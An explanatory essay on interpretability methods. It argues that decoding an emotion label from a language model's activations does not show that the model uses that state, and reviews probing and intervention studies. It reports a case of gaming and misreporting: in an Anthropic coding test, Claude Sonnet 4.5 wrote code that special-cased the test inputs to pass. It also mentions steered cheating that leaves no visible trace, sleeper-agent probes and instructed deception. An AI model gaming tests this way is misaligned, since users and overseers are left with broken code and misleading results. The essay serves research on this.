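# Decoding an emotion from a language model versus showing that the emotional state was used

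## Sounding emotional, carrying a state and using it

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They often write as though they had emotions, such as when they apologise, express delight or complain about a task. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have also found patterns of internal activity that go with particular emotion words. This lets them inspect a running model and report that "calm", "afraid" or "desperate" is active. Working out how much such a reading reveals about why the model behaves as it does is a separate and harder problem.

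*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding test that illustrates the difficulty. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a coding assistant, to write a function that adds up a list of numbers fast enough to pass a set of automatic tests. One test had a time limit of a ten-thousandth of a second, which no legitimate solution could meet. The model first tried Python's built-in sum function, which failed, as did its second attempt. It eventually noticed that the lists in the tests all rose in regular steps, and it wrote code that checks for such a list and applies a formula instead of adding. This code passed the tests but does not do the job it was meant for.

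Meanwhile, the researchers tracked how strongly the network's activity matched a pattern they had labelled "desperate". The match was low during the first attempt and rose as attempts failed. It was high while the assistant worked out the shortcut, and it fell once the tests passed.

A natural summary is that the assistant became desperate and therefore cheated. That sentence contains three claims. The first is that the output sounds emotional, which is barely true in this transcript, where the assistant complains that the time limit is "extremely strict". The second is that the label "desperate" is decodable from the internal state, meaning that a simple formula can predict the label from the network's activity, including on examples not used to fit the formula. The third, expressed by "therefore", is a claim of computational use, that the state the label names changed what the model did.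 This claim is true if changing the state, with all else held equal, would have changed the later processing or the behaviour.

### What a probe measures

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector at a position and adds it to that vector. If *h* enters the layer, *h* + *a* + *m* leaves it, where *a* comes from an attention step and *m* from a small network that works on that position alone. The running vector is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and token, and in emotion research they are usually values of the residual stream.

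Attention lets a token use information from earlier ones. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. For a later token, the layer also computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and combines the corresponding values, weighted by how well each key matches. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

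Earlier parts of a conversation can affect later ones through the words themselves and through the cache. Unless someone interferes with the activations, the words also determine what the cache contains, because the same model computes the same keys and values from the same text. A standard transformer has nowhere else to store a mood. Consistent with this, Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that stays active across a conversation. The patterns they found tracked the emotion relevant to the current text, although attention can retrieve earlier emotional content from the cache when it becomes relevant again.

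A probe is a simple classifier or projection that predicts a label from activations and leaves them unchanged. The kind behind the "desperate" reading rests on a difference of means. The researchers took 171 emotion words and had the model write stories about characters feeling each one, twelve stories on each of 100 topics. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms. They fed the stories back in, recorded the residual stream, and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The "desperate" direction is then

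*v*(desperate) = mean activation over desperate stories − mean activation over the stories for the different emotions.

The researchers also removed from each direction the components that accounted for half the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, because some of the raw signal had nothing to do with emotion. Projecting the activations at any token onto *v*(desperate) gives the reading for that token. A high reading means that the activations are shifted in a similar direction to the average shift for stories about desperate people. The name "desperate" comes from the researchers' prompt, and the calculation does not guarantee that it is the best description of what the direction responds to in a coding session.

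Probing only observes. Three other techniques interfere with the computation:

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.
- Ablation removes a component or a direction while the model runs.
- Patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how models process emotional situations, makes the same distinction among its methods. It treats probing as correlational evidence and patching as causal evidence, and it uses knockout experiments, a form of ablation, to test whether a component is necessary.

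### Each claim without the others

A system can sound emotional without carrying an emotional state. A two-line program that prints "Oh no, I'm so sorry!" whenever a test fails sounds contrite, but it has no state of contrition to decode or use. Language models are far more complicated, but their statements about themselves can be just as unfounded. Sofroniew and colleagues recall an earlier Claude model claiming to wear a blue blazer and a red tie.

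An emotion label can be decodable from a model's activations without the model using the emotion. If someone asked a model to count the letters in a sentence about a funeral, a probe would very probably read "sad" from the activations on that sentence. But the model doesn't need the sadness to count correctly, since the count would be the same for a sentence of equal length about a wedding. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, and much of it may be irrelevant to the task. Extracting some of it may not even require a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of the evidence for decodable emotion concepts with averaged static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers whatever its context.

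An emotion label can also be decodable when nobody in the text expresses the emotion. In one of the Anthropic experiments, a cheerful user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and are free of pain, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose. At 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the later layers showed a higher "terrified" reading than at 1,000, and the gap was widest at the last position before the assistant's reply. Nobody had expressed terror by that point, since the user's message was happy and the assistant had not yet written anything. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a clearer case. Researchers put a pain state into a model's activations and could still decode it at the point where the model forms its answer, though the model did not report pain.

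The case where a model uses an emotional state without expressing it matters most to anyone who monitors the model by reading its output. When the Anthropic researchers steered towards "desperate" on the coding task, the assistant cheated more often, but its reasoning in the transcript they present shows no clear sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also raised the rate of cheating, and there the emotion was obvious ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."). Visible emotion was therefore a poor guide to how much steering had changed the behaviour.

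In those runs the researchers knew the state was present because they had put it there. A model could also use a state that a probe misses. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to build a classifier for the emotion a character carries throughout a dialogue, shown or hidden. Choosing among fifteen emotions, it was right on 39% to 83% of held-out examples, depending on the scenario, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. They concluded that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably encodes it nonlinearly or holds it implicitly in the keys and values. Either way, the state could influence later text while a linear probe on the residual stream failed to detect it. The experiment didn't demonstrate such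 a state, but the classifier's failure isn't evidence against one.

### Constraint, and two kinds of use

An emotion can be described by its function, as a constraint that limits or biases what a system does next. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), describes how fear in people narrows attention toward threats, speeds up decisions about them and makes a person inclined to avoid them or flee. The modest counterpart in a language model is a state that, given the same task and preceding words, makes some continuations more likely than others, for instance taking a shortcut rather than admitting that the test is unreasonable.

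*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Zare would reserve real emotional stakes for variables that limit a system whether or not anything in the system describes them. A depleted battery limits a robot in this way, whereas a language model can write a sentence about depletion and contradict it in the next. An emotion direction in a language model has not met this standard, and current experiments mostly test the weaker sense, bias.

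A model needs some concept of grief to say how the widow in a story feels. Emotion is the subject matter here, so removing the concept should spoil the answer, just as removing the concept of France would spoil an answer about its capital. *Whether, Not Which* tests this grasp of emotion with clinical vignettes that describe situations without emotion words. Writing in an emotional tone belongs in the same category. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced emotional expression to particular neurons and attention heads and changed the tone of the output by intervening on them. This leaves open whether the same components affect anything other than tone.

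In the other kind of use, which the coding case suggests, the emotion concept biases a task that has nothing to do with emotion. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) tests for this by altering the model's hidden activations to induce a state defined by three numbers, for valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal and dominance. It then scores the model's performance. The prompt contains only a task description and never changes, so emotional wording in it cannot explain a difference in score. Evidence of the first kind of use does not establish the second, because a model might name a character's grief correctly and still write the same code whatever emotion concept was active.

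*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) borrows a related distinction from the psychologists Itkes and Kron, who separate semantic valence, stored knowledge that something is good or bad, from affective valence, a current response of pleasantness or unpleasantness. This doesn't match the distinction between carrying a state and using it exactly, because knowledge can also influence behaviour. An actor who tracks an injured character's pain moves differently on stage without being in pain. Similarly, a model steered towards "desperate" may be applying what it has learned about how desperate people behave to the assistant it is portraying, which would still change the code it writes.

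It is also unclear whose emotion the activations encode. Zare points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions represented the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories, with no significant sign of a separate set for the assistant. Showing computational use does not require settling this question, because if changing the direction changes the code, the state could affect the code regardless of whose emotion it represented.

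### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion". Under their definition, abstract representations of emotion concepts inside the model must also mediate those patterns. They state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language post about the research, compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance, and warns against taking a model's emotional language at face value.

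Goldenberg and Gross think the term claims too much. They hold that an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation together and sustains the change over an episode, while the directions in Claude alter the output as any other feature of the context would. Zare similarly concludes that the interventions establish a weak, role-neutral form of use. Williams, who likewise defines functional states by their causal role and leaves consciousness aside, adds that not every downstream effect is enough. The psychologists overstate part of their case when they write that each pass through the network has a fixed structure with no narrowing of attention. The wiring is fixed, but the attention weights depend on the activations, so an emotion direction could in principle concentrate attention on some tokens at the expense of others. The Anthropic study did not report testing this. It is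 reasonable to ask for such evidence, but a study can establish computational use without it.

The definition covers both expression and behaviour, so it includes the composed cheating and the outburst in capitals. It requires mediation in each case. The original coding transcript, in which the "desperate" reading rose before the assistant cheated, does not establish mediation by itself, because the failed tests could have separately raised the reading and prompted the shortcut.

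## Why a readable label does not show that the label was used

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the "desperate" state contributed to the cheating on the coding task, because it would give the same readings if the failed tests had separately caused both the state and the cheating.

### From the prompt to the label and the behaviour

The text determines a model's activations, so the vector at a given layer and token is *h* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the text up to that point and *f* is all the processing so far. The vector cannot contain more information about the emotion in a passage than the passage does. If a probe can decode "sad" from *h*, the processing has preserved some trace of the sadness in the text, in a form simple enough for the probe to detect.

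Networks preserve a lot of information that they don't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes studies in which probes could decode significant information from networks with random weights, which had not learned to do anything with their input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole text, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of it.

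The text that puts a label into the activations also shapes the behaviour, so it may be a common cause of both. The label can then predict the behaviour without influencing it. A common cause can also lie inside the network. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a layer whose activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Observing the model on more prompts does not rule this out.

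A probe can read a label from a layer even if no later layer uses it. A later component takes its input from the residual stream by multiplying the activation vector *h* by a weight matrix *W*. If *v* is the direction the probe reads and *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *αv*) = *Wh* for any amount *α*, so moving the activations along *v* doesn't change what the component computes. If this holds for every later component, the label has no effect on the output. Real networks also rescale the vector before each step, and few directions have an effect of exactly zero, so researchers have to measure how large the effect is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe information that later computation never accesses as "leftover" from earlier processing.

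In a standard transformer, some activations cannot affect the reply. The last layer's output at a token is used only to predict the next token. In the middle of a user's message, the next token is already given, so the prediction goes unused. A probe might well read "afraid" from the last layer's output at a word halfway through the message, but the reply does not depend on that output. It depends on the keys and values at that word, which the network computed before the last layer finished.

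### Two copies of an emotion, one of them idle

A model with two numbers for its activation and one for its output can reproduce the problem. Let *e* be the emotion in the prompt, with +1 for calm and −1 for desperate. The model copies *e* into both coordinates of its activation, *h* = (*e*, *e*), and computes its output from the second coordinate alone, *y* = 2*h*₂. A probe that reports the first coordinate always identifies the emotion correctly. The table shows the results of flipping the sign of one coordinate at a time, starting from a calm prompt.

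| Intervention | Activation *h* | Probe reading (*h*₁) | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Flip the first coordinate | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Flip the second coordinate | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 |

Without interventions, the output *y* is always exactly twice the probe reading, so testing more prompts would only confirm the correlation. Flipping the coordinate that the probe reads changes the reading but not the output. The output reverses when we flip the other coordinate, even though the probe still reads calm.

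This model does use the emotion, but through a coordinate that the probe does not read. Suppose instead that the second coordinate records whether the tests have passed, and that in the researchers' data the tests always passed when the prompt was calm and failed when it was desperate. Every number in the table stays the same, but the emotion no longer affects the output. The researchers can distinguish the two cases only with inputs that break this pattern, such as a calm prompt with failed tests.

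The usual way of finding an emotion direction, subtracting the average desperate activation from the average calm one, would not identify the coordinate that affects *y* either. The difference is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which points equally along both coordinates. Projecting onto it gives another perfect probe. So does projecting onto any direction (*w*₁, *w*₂) whose coordinates have a positive sum, since the reading is then (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*e*. Steering along (2, 2) would change the output *y*, but only one of the direction's two components would cause the change.

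### How researchers came to distrust probe accuracy

Probing became popular in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used it to find out what a network had learned about grammar. They sometimes treated a probe's high accuracy as evidence of how the network did its task. Belinkov argues in a review that in much of this early work, researchers assumed the network used the information the probe found.

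Hewitt and Liang questioned a more basic assumption, that a probe's high accuracy reflects the network at all. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary got a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored almost as well on parts of speech, at 97.2%, but only 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points.

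Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes decoded parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily identify the word from the first layer and use it to guess the label. For the same reason, researchers compare emotion probes with static word vectors.

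The random-label control for individual words does not apply directly to properties of whole passages, such as mood. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the shuffled version. An emotion reading that rises over a coding session needs a similar check, because the probe might be tracking the number of attempts, which also rises.

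Control tasks test whether the probe found something in the activations, but not whether the network needed it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy that comes closer to testing this. They trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

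In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses a property by deleting that property from its activations. The procedure fits a linear probe, removes from the activations the directions the probe relies on, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe does appreciably better than always giving the most common label. BERT then predicts the word from the altered activations.

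Probes on BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Probes decoded fine-grained part of speech with similar accuracy, 89.5%, but deleting it cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

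Deleting directions harms word prediction regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. Deleting the 585 directions that encoded part of speech reduced word prediction accuracy to 12%, while deleting 585 random directions reduced it to 56%, so much of the drop was specific to the information they had removed. For grammatical relations between words, which took up 738 directions, accuracy was 7% after the targeted deletion and 12% after the random one, a much smaller difference.

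The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the setting. In the test above, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about where phrases start and end lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than random deletion did. BERT seems to make a little use of phrase boundaries in that setting, though far less than a probe accuracy of 85% might suggest. Barez and colleagues warn that finding no change is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer in another way.

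This criticism had become standard by the time Belinkov wrote his review, and he treats the gap between correlation and causation as a main limitation of probing. But he also cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract from their activations. If a property is easy to decode, that can therefore be a reason to suspect that the model uses it, and can help researchers choose what to test.

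### Representation as use

Philosophers draw a similar distinction when they ask what makes something a representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information, since someone who knows how a rock came to be in its present condition can learn things from it. A natural response is that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. Nobody designed an emotion direction to represent desperation, so if the direction has that function, the obvious place to look is in what the rest of the network does with the direction.

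The philosopher Harding turned this idea into criteria for language models in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that she requires a pattern of activations to carry information about a property, the system to use this information to perform a task, and the pattern to be able to misrepresent the property. Like the philosopher Shea, she wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. Flipping the second coordinate in the toy model creates a misrepresentation. The prompt is calm, but the coordinate now stands for desperation, and the output goes wrong in the way we would expect if the prompt were desperate. Flipping the first coordinate also creates an error, but the output does not change because nothing in the model uses that coordinate.

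*Representation in large language models* largely agrees with Harding about information and use, but it rejects misrepresentation as a criterion and holds that a general account should not define representation relative to a task. A task-relative definition has an advantage for emotions in language models, because saying only that a model represents grief does not specify which tasks it uses the concept for.

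Neuroscientists face the same issue when they decode a stimulus from one region of the brain. *Use and usability* (2026) considers information that a brain area holds in a convenient format but does not make available to the rest of the system. Such information may not count as a representation, because it would have no role in producing or explaining the organism's behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues make the demand for use into a rule about evidence. They borrow the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs, and hold that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Applied to the coding task, the rungs are:

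- Association: the "desperate" reading tends to be high when the assistant cheats.
- Intervention: steering towards "desperate" makes the assistant cheat more often on the tested prompts.
- Counterfactual: in this particular session, the assistant would not have cheated if the "desperate" state had been weaker.

Probing can show only that a model's internal state is associated with an emotion label, while steering, ablation and patching can show what happens when researchers change that state. The claim that desperation made the assistant cheat in the original transcript is counterfactual, because it implies that the assistant would not have cheated in that session without the desperation. To test it, a researcher would also have to specify what stays fixed while the state changes.

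In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of the claims they could score were worded in a way that allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure is rough because language models annotated the claims under human supervision, different models agreed only moderately, and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowered it to 47%. It measures how readers could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues say it does not show that the findings are unreliable.

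Researchers use the verb "encode" differently. For Joshi and colleagues, saying that a model encodes a concept requires knowing that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues allow a probe to establish that a property "is encoded", meaning only that the information is present. Two researchers could therefore accept the same experimental result and disagree about whether the model encodes the property. Calling the property "decodable" avoids this disagreement.

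A probe can help predict a behavior even if the state it detects does not cause that behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. The probe compares activations on pairs of short exchanges, such as the assistant answering yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous. It distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. A "desperate" reading could likewise serve as a warning of cheating even if the desperate state did not cause it, as long as the two continued to occur together. Whether the state causes the cheating matters when someone wants to prevent the cheating by suppressing the state, or needs to know whether the warning will still work in untested conditions.

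### A truth probe taken apart

Recent experiments have compared decoding and use directly, on concepts that are easier to score than emotions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label True or False. The probe's reading, taken from activations recorded just before the answer, was higher for a randomly chosen true statement than for a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

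To examine the probe's direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list, here of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in each altered the model's preference for True over False. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's preference was most sensitive.

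They then subtracted chosen features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still gave valid answers throughout. By contrast, the probe's reading moved about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones.

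The contrast between 27% and 6% is the most favourable available. Over five repeats with 23 features in each set, the shared features flipped an average of 10.5% of answers and the probe-only features 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The shared features flipped more answers each time, but the probe-only features clearly had some effect too, since random features flipped only 1%.

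Removing the whole direction that the probe found flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the study also does not show that the model ignores that direction. As with the direction (2, 2) in the toy model, the whole direction has an effect, but its geometry does not reveal which parts are responsible. One reason is that a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, accounting for how active each one was, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers. A probe can therefore help researchers find the features that affect the answers, but Tiwari and colleagues had to remove features to learn which selection had worked.

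These results are causal only in a narrow sense. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. The model's accuracy when instructed to deceive fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make it more honest. The features pushed answers towards True, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model consults a record of what is true. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

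### Counting squares and rectangles

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what could be decoded from a model and what affected its answer. They used a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats square pieces of an image as tokens and adds a special token, CLS, from which it produces its answer. They trained it to count up to ten black squares and rectangles on a blank background until it made no mistakes. Then they fitted linear probes for the count at each layer and also patched tokens from one image into another.

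In the last layers, probes on the tokens for image patches that contained an object could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. The model answers from the CLS token, so an object token can affect the answer only while attention can still carry information from it to CLS, and attention seems to have finished doing so by that stage. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token in between, which would allow later layers to correct a patched value.

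The middle layers gave the opposite result. Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy of it with B removed. They patched the token for A from the two-object run into the one-object run. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although the picture still contained one object. The reverse swap changed the answer from 2 to 1. The token for A evidently carried information about the rest of the image, yet probes on object tokens at those layers recovered the count poorly.

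The token probably did not carry an exact count. When the original image had three objects and the altered one had only a rectangle, patching in the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang saw similar patterns over 20 pairs of images, and they call their account of the attention mechanism preliminary. Their probes were linear and were applied to one token at a time, so they could miss information that was encoded nonlinearly or spread over several tokens. This limits the probes as evidence of whether the count was present, but it does not affect the patching result, which did not depend on decoding anything first.

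### When the probe fails

A model may use information that a probe fails to decode, because the probes in common use are much too weak to detect every form of information. Elazar and colleagues wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. That would hold for a probe that could detect information in any form.

A small change to the toy model shows how a linear probe can miss an emotion that fully determines the output. Let *s* be +1 or −1 at random, unrelated to the emotion, and let the activation be *h* = (*s*, *se*). Calm prompts now produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and desperate prompts produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no emotion direction, and neither coordinate is correlated with the emotion. But *h*₁*h*₂ = *s*²*e* = *e*, so a model that computes *y* = 2*h*₁*h*₂ outputs 2 for every calm prompt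 and −2 for every desperate one.

A probe can also fail because it was trained on the wrong layer or token, or on too few examples. Barez and colleagues therefore say it is improper to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that the information is absent. If a linear probe for "desperate" failed, that would be evidence only against a linearly readable state at the layers and tokens the researchers probed. They could not test for other forms of the state by removing the probe's direction, because the probe would not have found a direction to remove. They would have to change the activations more broadly, as Huang and Chang did when they moved whole tokens from one run to another.

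## What decoding studies of emotion have found, and what word statistics can reproduce

Sofroniew and colleagues computed directions for 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged activations over stories, from the 50th token onward, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. What a high reading can mean depends on the details of how the directions were computed.

The model wrote 205,200 stories, 1,200 for each emotion. It was not allowed to name the emotion, so it had to convey the feeling through the setting and what the character does, says, thinks and physically feels. Every emotion got the same 100 topics, so topics such as evictions and weddings contribute about equally to every average and mostly cancel out in the subtraction.

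To clean up the directions, the researchers used the principal components of the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. These are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. If *u*₁ to *u*ₖ are the components that together account for half the variance, the cleaned version of an emotion direction *v* is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u*₁)*u*₁ − … − (*v*·*u*ₖ)*u*ₖ.

After this step, changes in the activations along *u*₁ to *u*ₖ no longer affect a reading. The step reduced token-to-token noise in the readings, though the researchers report that their qualitative findings hold without it.

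Subtracting the overall mean removes only what stories about different emotions have in common. The resulting direction still contains whatever sets desperate stories apart, which could be the concept of desperation or the vocabulary that comes with it, such as words for debts, deadlines and pleading.

### Readings on new text

To check that the directions respond to emotion outside the stories, the Anthropic researchers wrote twelve user messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In the "desperate" message, the user has been unemployed for 18 months, run out of savings and just received an eviction notice. They took the readings at the last token before the assistant's reply, and the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" reading also rose on all twelve messages, which fits an assistant that tends to reply with sympathy.

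These messages still contain words that often occur in emotional text. A message about a dog that died this morning shares words with other sad messages, so a high "sad" reading needn't reflect much understanding of the situation. The Tylenol test is harder to explain this way because only the dose changes. In the early layers, the "terrified" reading at the digit that differs showed no systematic difference between doses. The reading rose with the dose only after the network had combined the number with the rest of the message.

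Three other tests kept most of the words the same and varied the context:

- A user says that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The later layers carried the difference in the "happy" reading into the identical part, and it was pronounced just before the reply.
- A user says that they are feeling an emotion or not feeling it. In early layers the emotion word raised the reading in both cases, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero.
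- A text says that one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another, then mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, the "calm" reading rose in the later layers and the other person's emotion stayed low.

Sofroniew and colleagues also computed the principal components of the 171 directions. The largest accounts for about a quarter of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which makes it a valence axis. The second largest accounts for about 15% and separates serene or reflective emotions from angry and playful ones, which makes it roughly an arousal axis. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions on the two axes correlated with those ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

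The researchers treat the match between a model's emotion directions and human ratings as a sanity check rather than strong evidence that the model has something like human emotions. They expected that a simple embedding model, or even the emotion words alone, might show a similar structure.

### What averaged word vectors can do

In *World Properties without World Models*, the psychologist Elan Barenholtz tested what word statistics alone can reproduce. Barenholtz used three published sets of static word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. Each set represents a word as 300 numbers that summarise which other words tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order. No neural network processes the story.

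Anthropic has not released its stories, so Barenholtz used a set from an independent replication, in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote stories from the same prompt for 12 of the emotions. The set's creator discarded more than a third of the generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion, which left 709 stories. Barenholtz used nearly the same method to build directions from stories on three quarters of the topics, then tested them on 188 stories about the remaining topics.

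One measure of success is AUC, the area under the curve. For the "sad" direction, it is the probability that a randomly chosen sad story gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen story about another emotion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two sad stories have readings of 0.9 and 0.4, and three stories about other emotions have readings of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the sad story has the higher reading in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

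Barenholtz also assigned each story to whichever of the 12 emotions had the highest reading. Accuracy on this task is lower than the AUC because the correct emotion's direction has to give a higher reading than all eleven others. Guessing uniformly at random would be right 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion 11.2%. The ranges below cover the three sets of word vectors.

| Test material | Source of the directions | AUC | Accuracy |
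|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 12 emotions | Stories on other topics | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| Stories, 12 emotions | The emotion words alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Reddit comments, 27 emotions | Other comments | 0.79–0.82 | – |
| Reddit comments without emotion words | Other comments | 0.78–0.81 | – |
| Sentences about pain, against controls | Other sentences | 0.85–0.88 | – |

The ban on naming the emotion therefore removes one word and its synonyms but leaves the vocabulary that usually surrounds them, so it excludes much less information about the emotion than it appears to. Barenholtz cites Anthropic's example of a desperate story, about an unemployed man who faces arrest and whose wife has left him. A vector for the word "desperate" already contains information about many of the words in that story, because they occur near it in ordinary text. The Reddit comments support this explanation,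 since removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered AUC by only about one point.

The pain sentences come from work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg on a pain direction in 25 open models. Barenholtz could use the original sentences, so the word vectors can be compared with the language models. The models' AUC on these sentences ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, somewhat higher than that of the word vectors. The models had a clearer advantage in separating pain from intense positive experiences. Word vectors did this with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while the pain direction separated the two in every language model. A model's activations evidently hold information about pain that averaged word vectors lack.

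The size of that advantage is unknown for emotions. Barenholtz's stories had a different author from Anthropic's and covered 12 emotions instead of 171, so the accuracies in the table can't be used to estimate how much more accurately emotions could be decoded from Claude's activations on the same texts. But they show that a method with no access to a language model can pass the kind of test that the Anthropic researchers used to argue that their directions represent concepts rather than words.

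Barenholtz notes that the baseline of averaged word vectors cannot test Anthropic's dose scenarios, where a single quantity varies and the wording stays nearly the same. The baseline also cannot reproduce the results of the test with two people, because "Ana is calm but Ben is afraid" and "Ana is afraid but Ben is calm" contain the same words and so have the same average. No probe on that average could identify whose emotion is whose. These tests give better evidence of contextual processing than the high readings on emotional stories.

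Static word vectors also cannot reproduce the results of interventions, because they have no later layers for a change to affect. Barenholtz leaves steering results out of the comparison for this reason. The word-vector results concern what an emotion label describes, and they cannot show whether a model uses its emotion directions. Even if the "desperate" direction only summarized desperate-sounding vocabulary, the network could still use that summary when it chooses between a shortcut and an honest report of failure.

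### The same recipe in Gemma

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, compared words with network activations in a single model, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 205,200 stories from Anthropic's published prompt, and Hollowell built 171 emotion directions from Gemma's activations on them.

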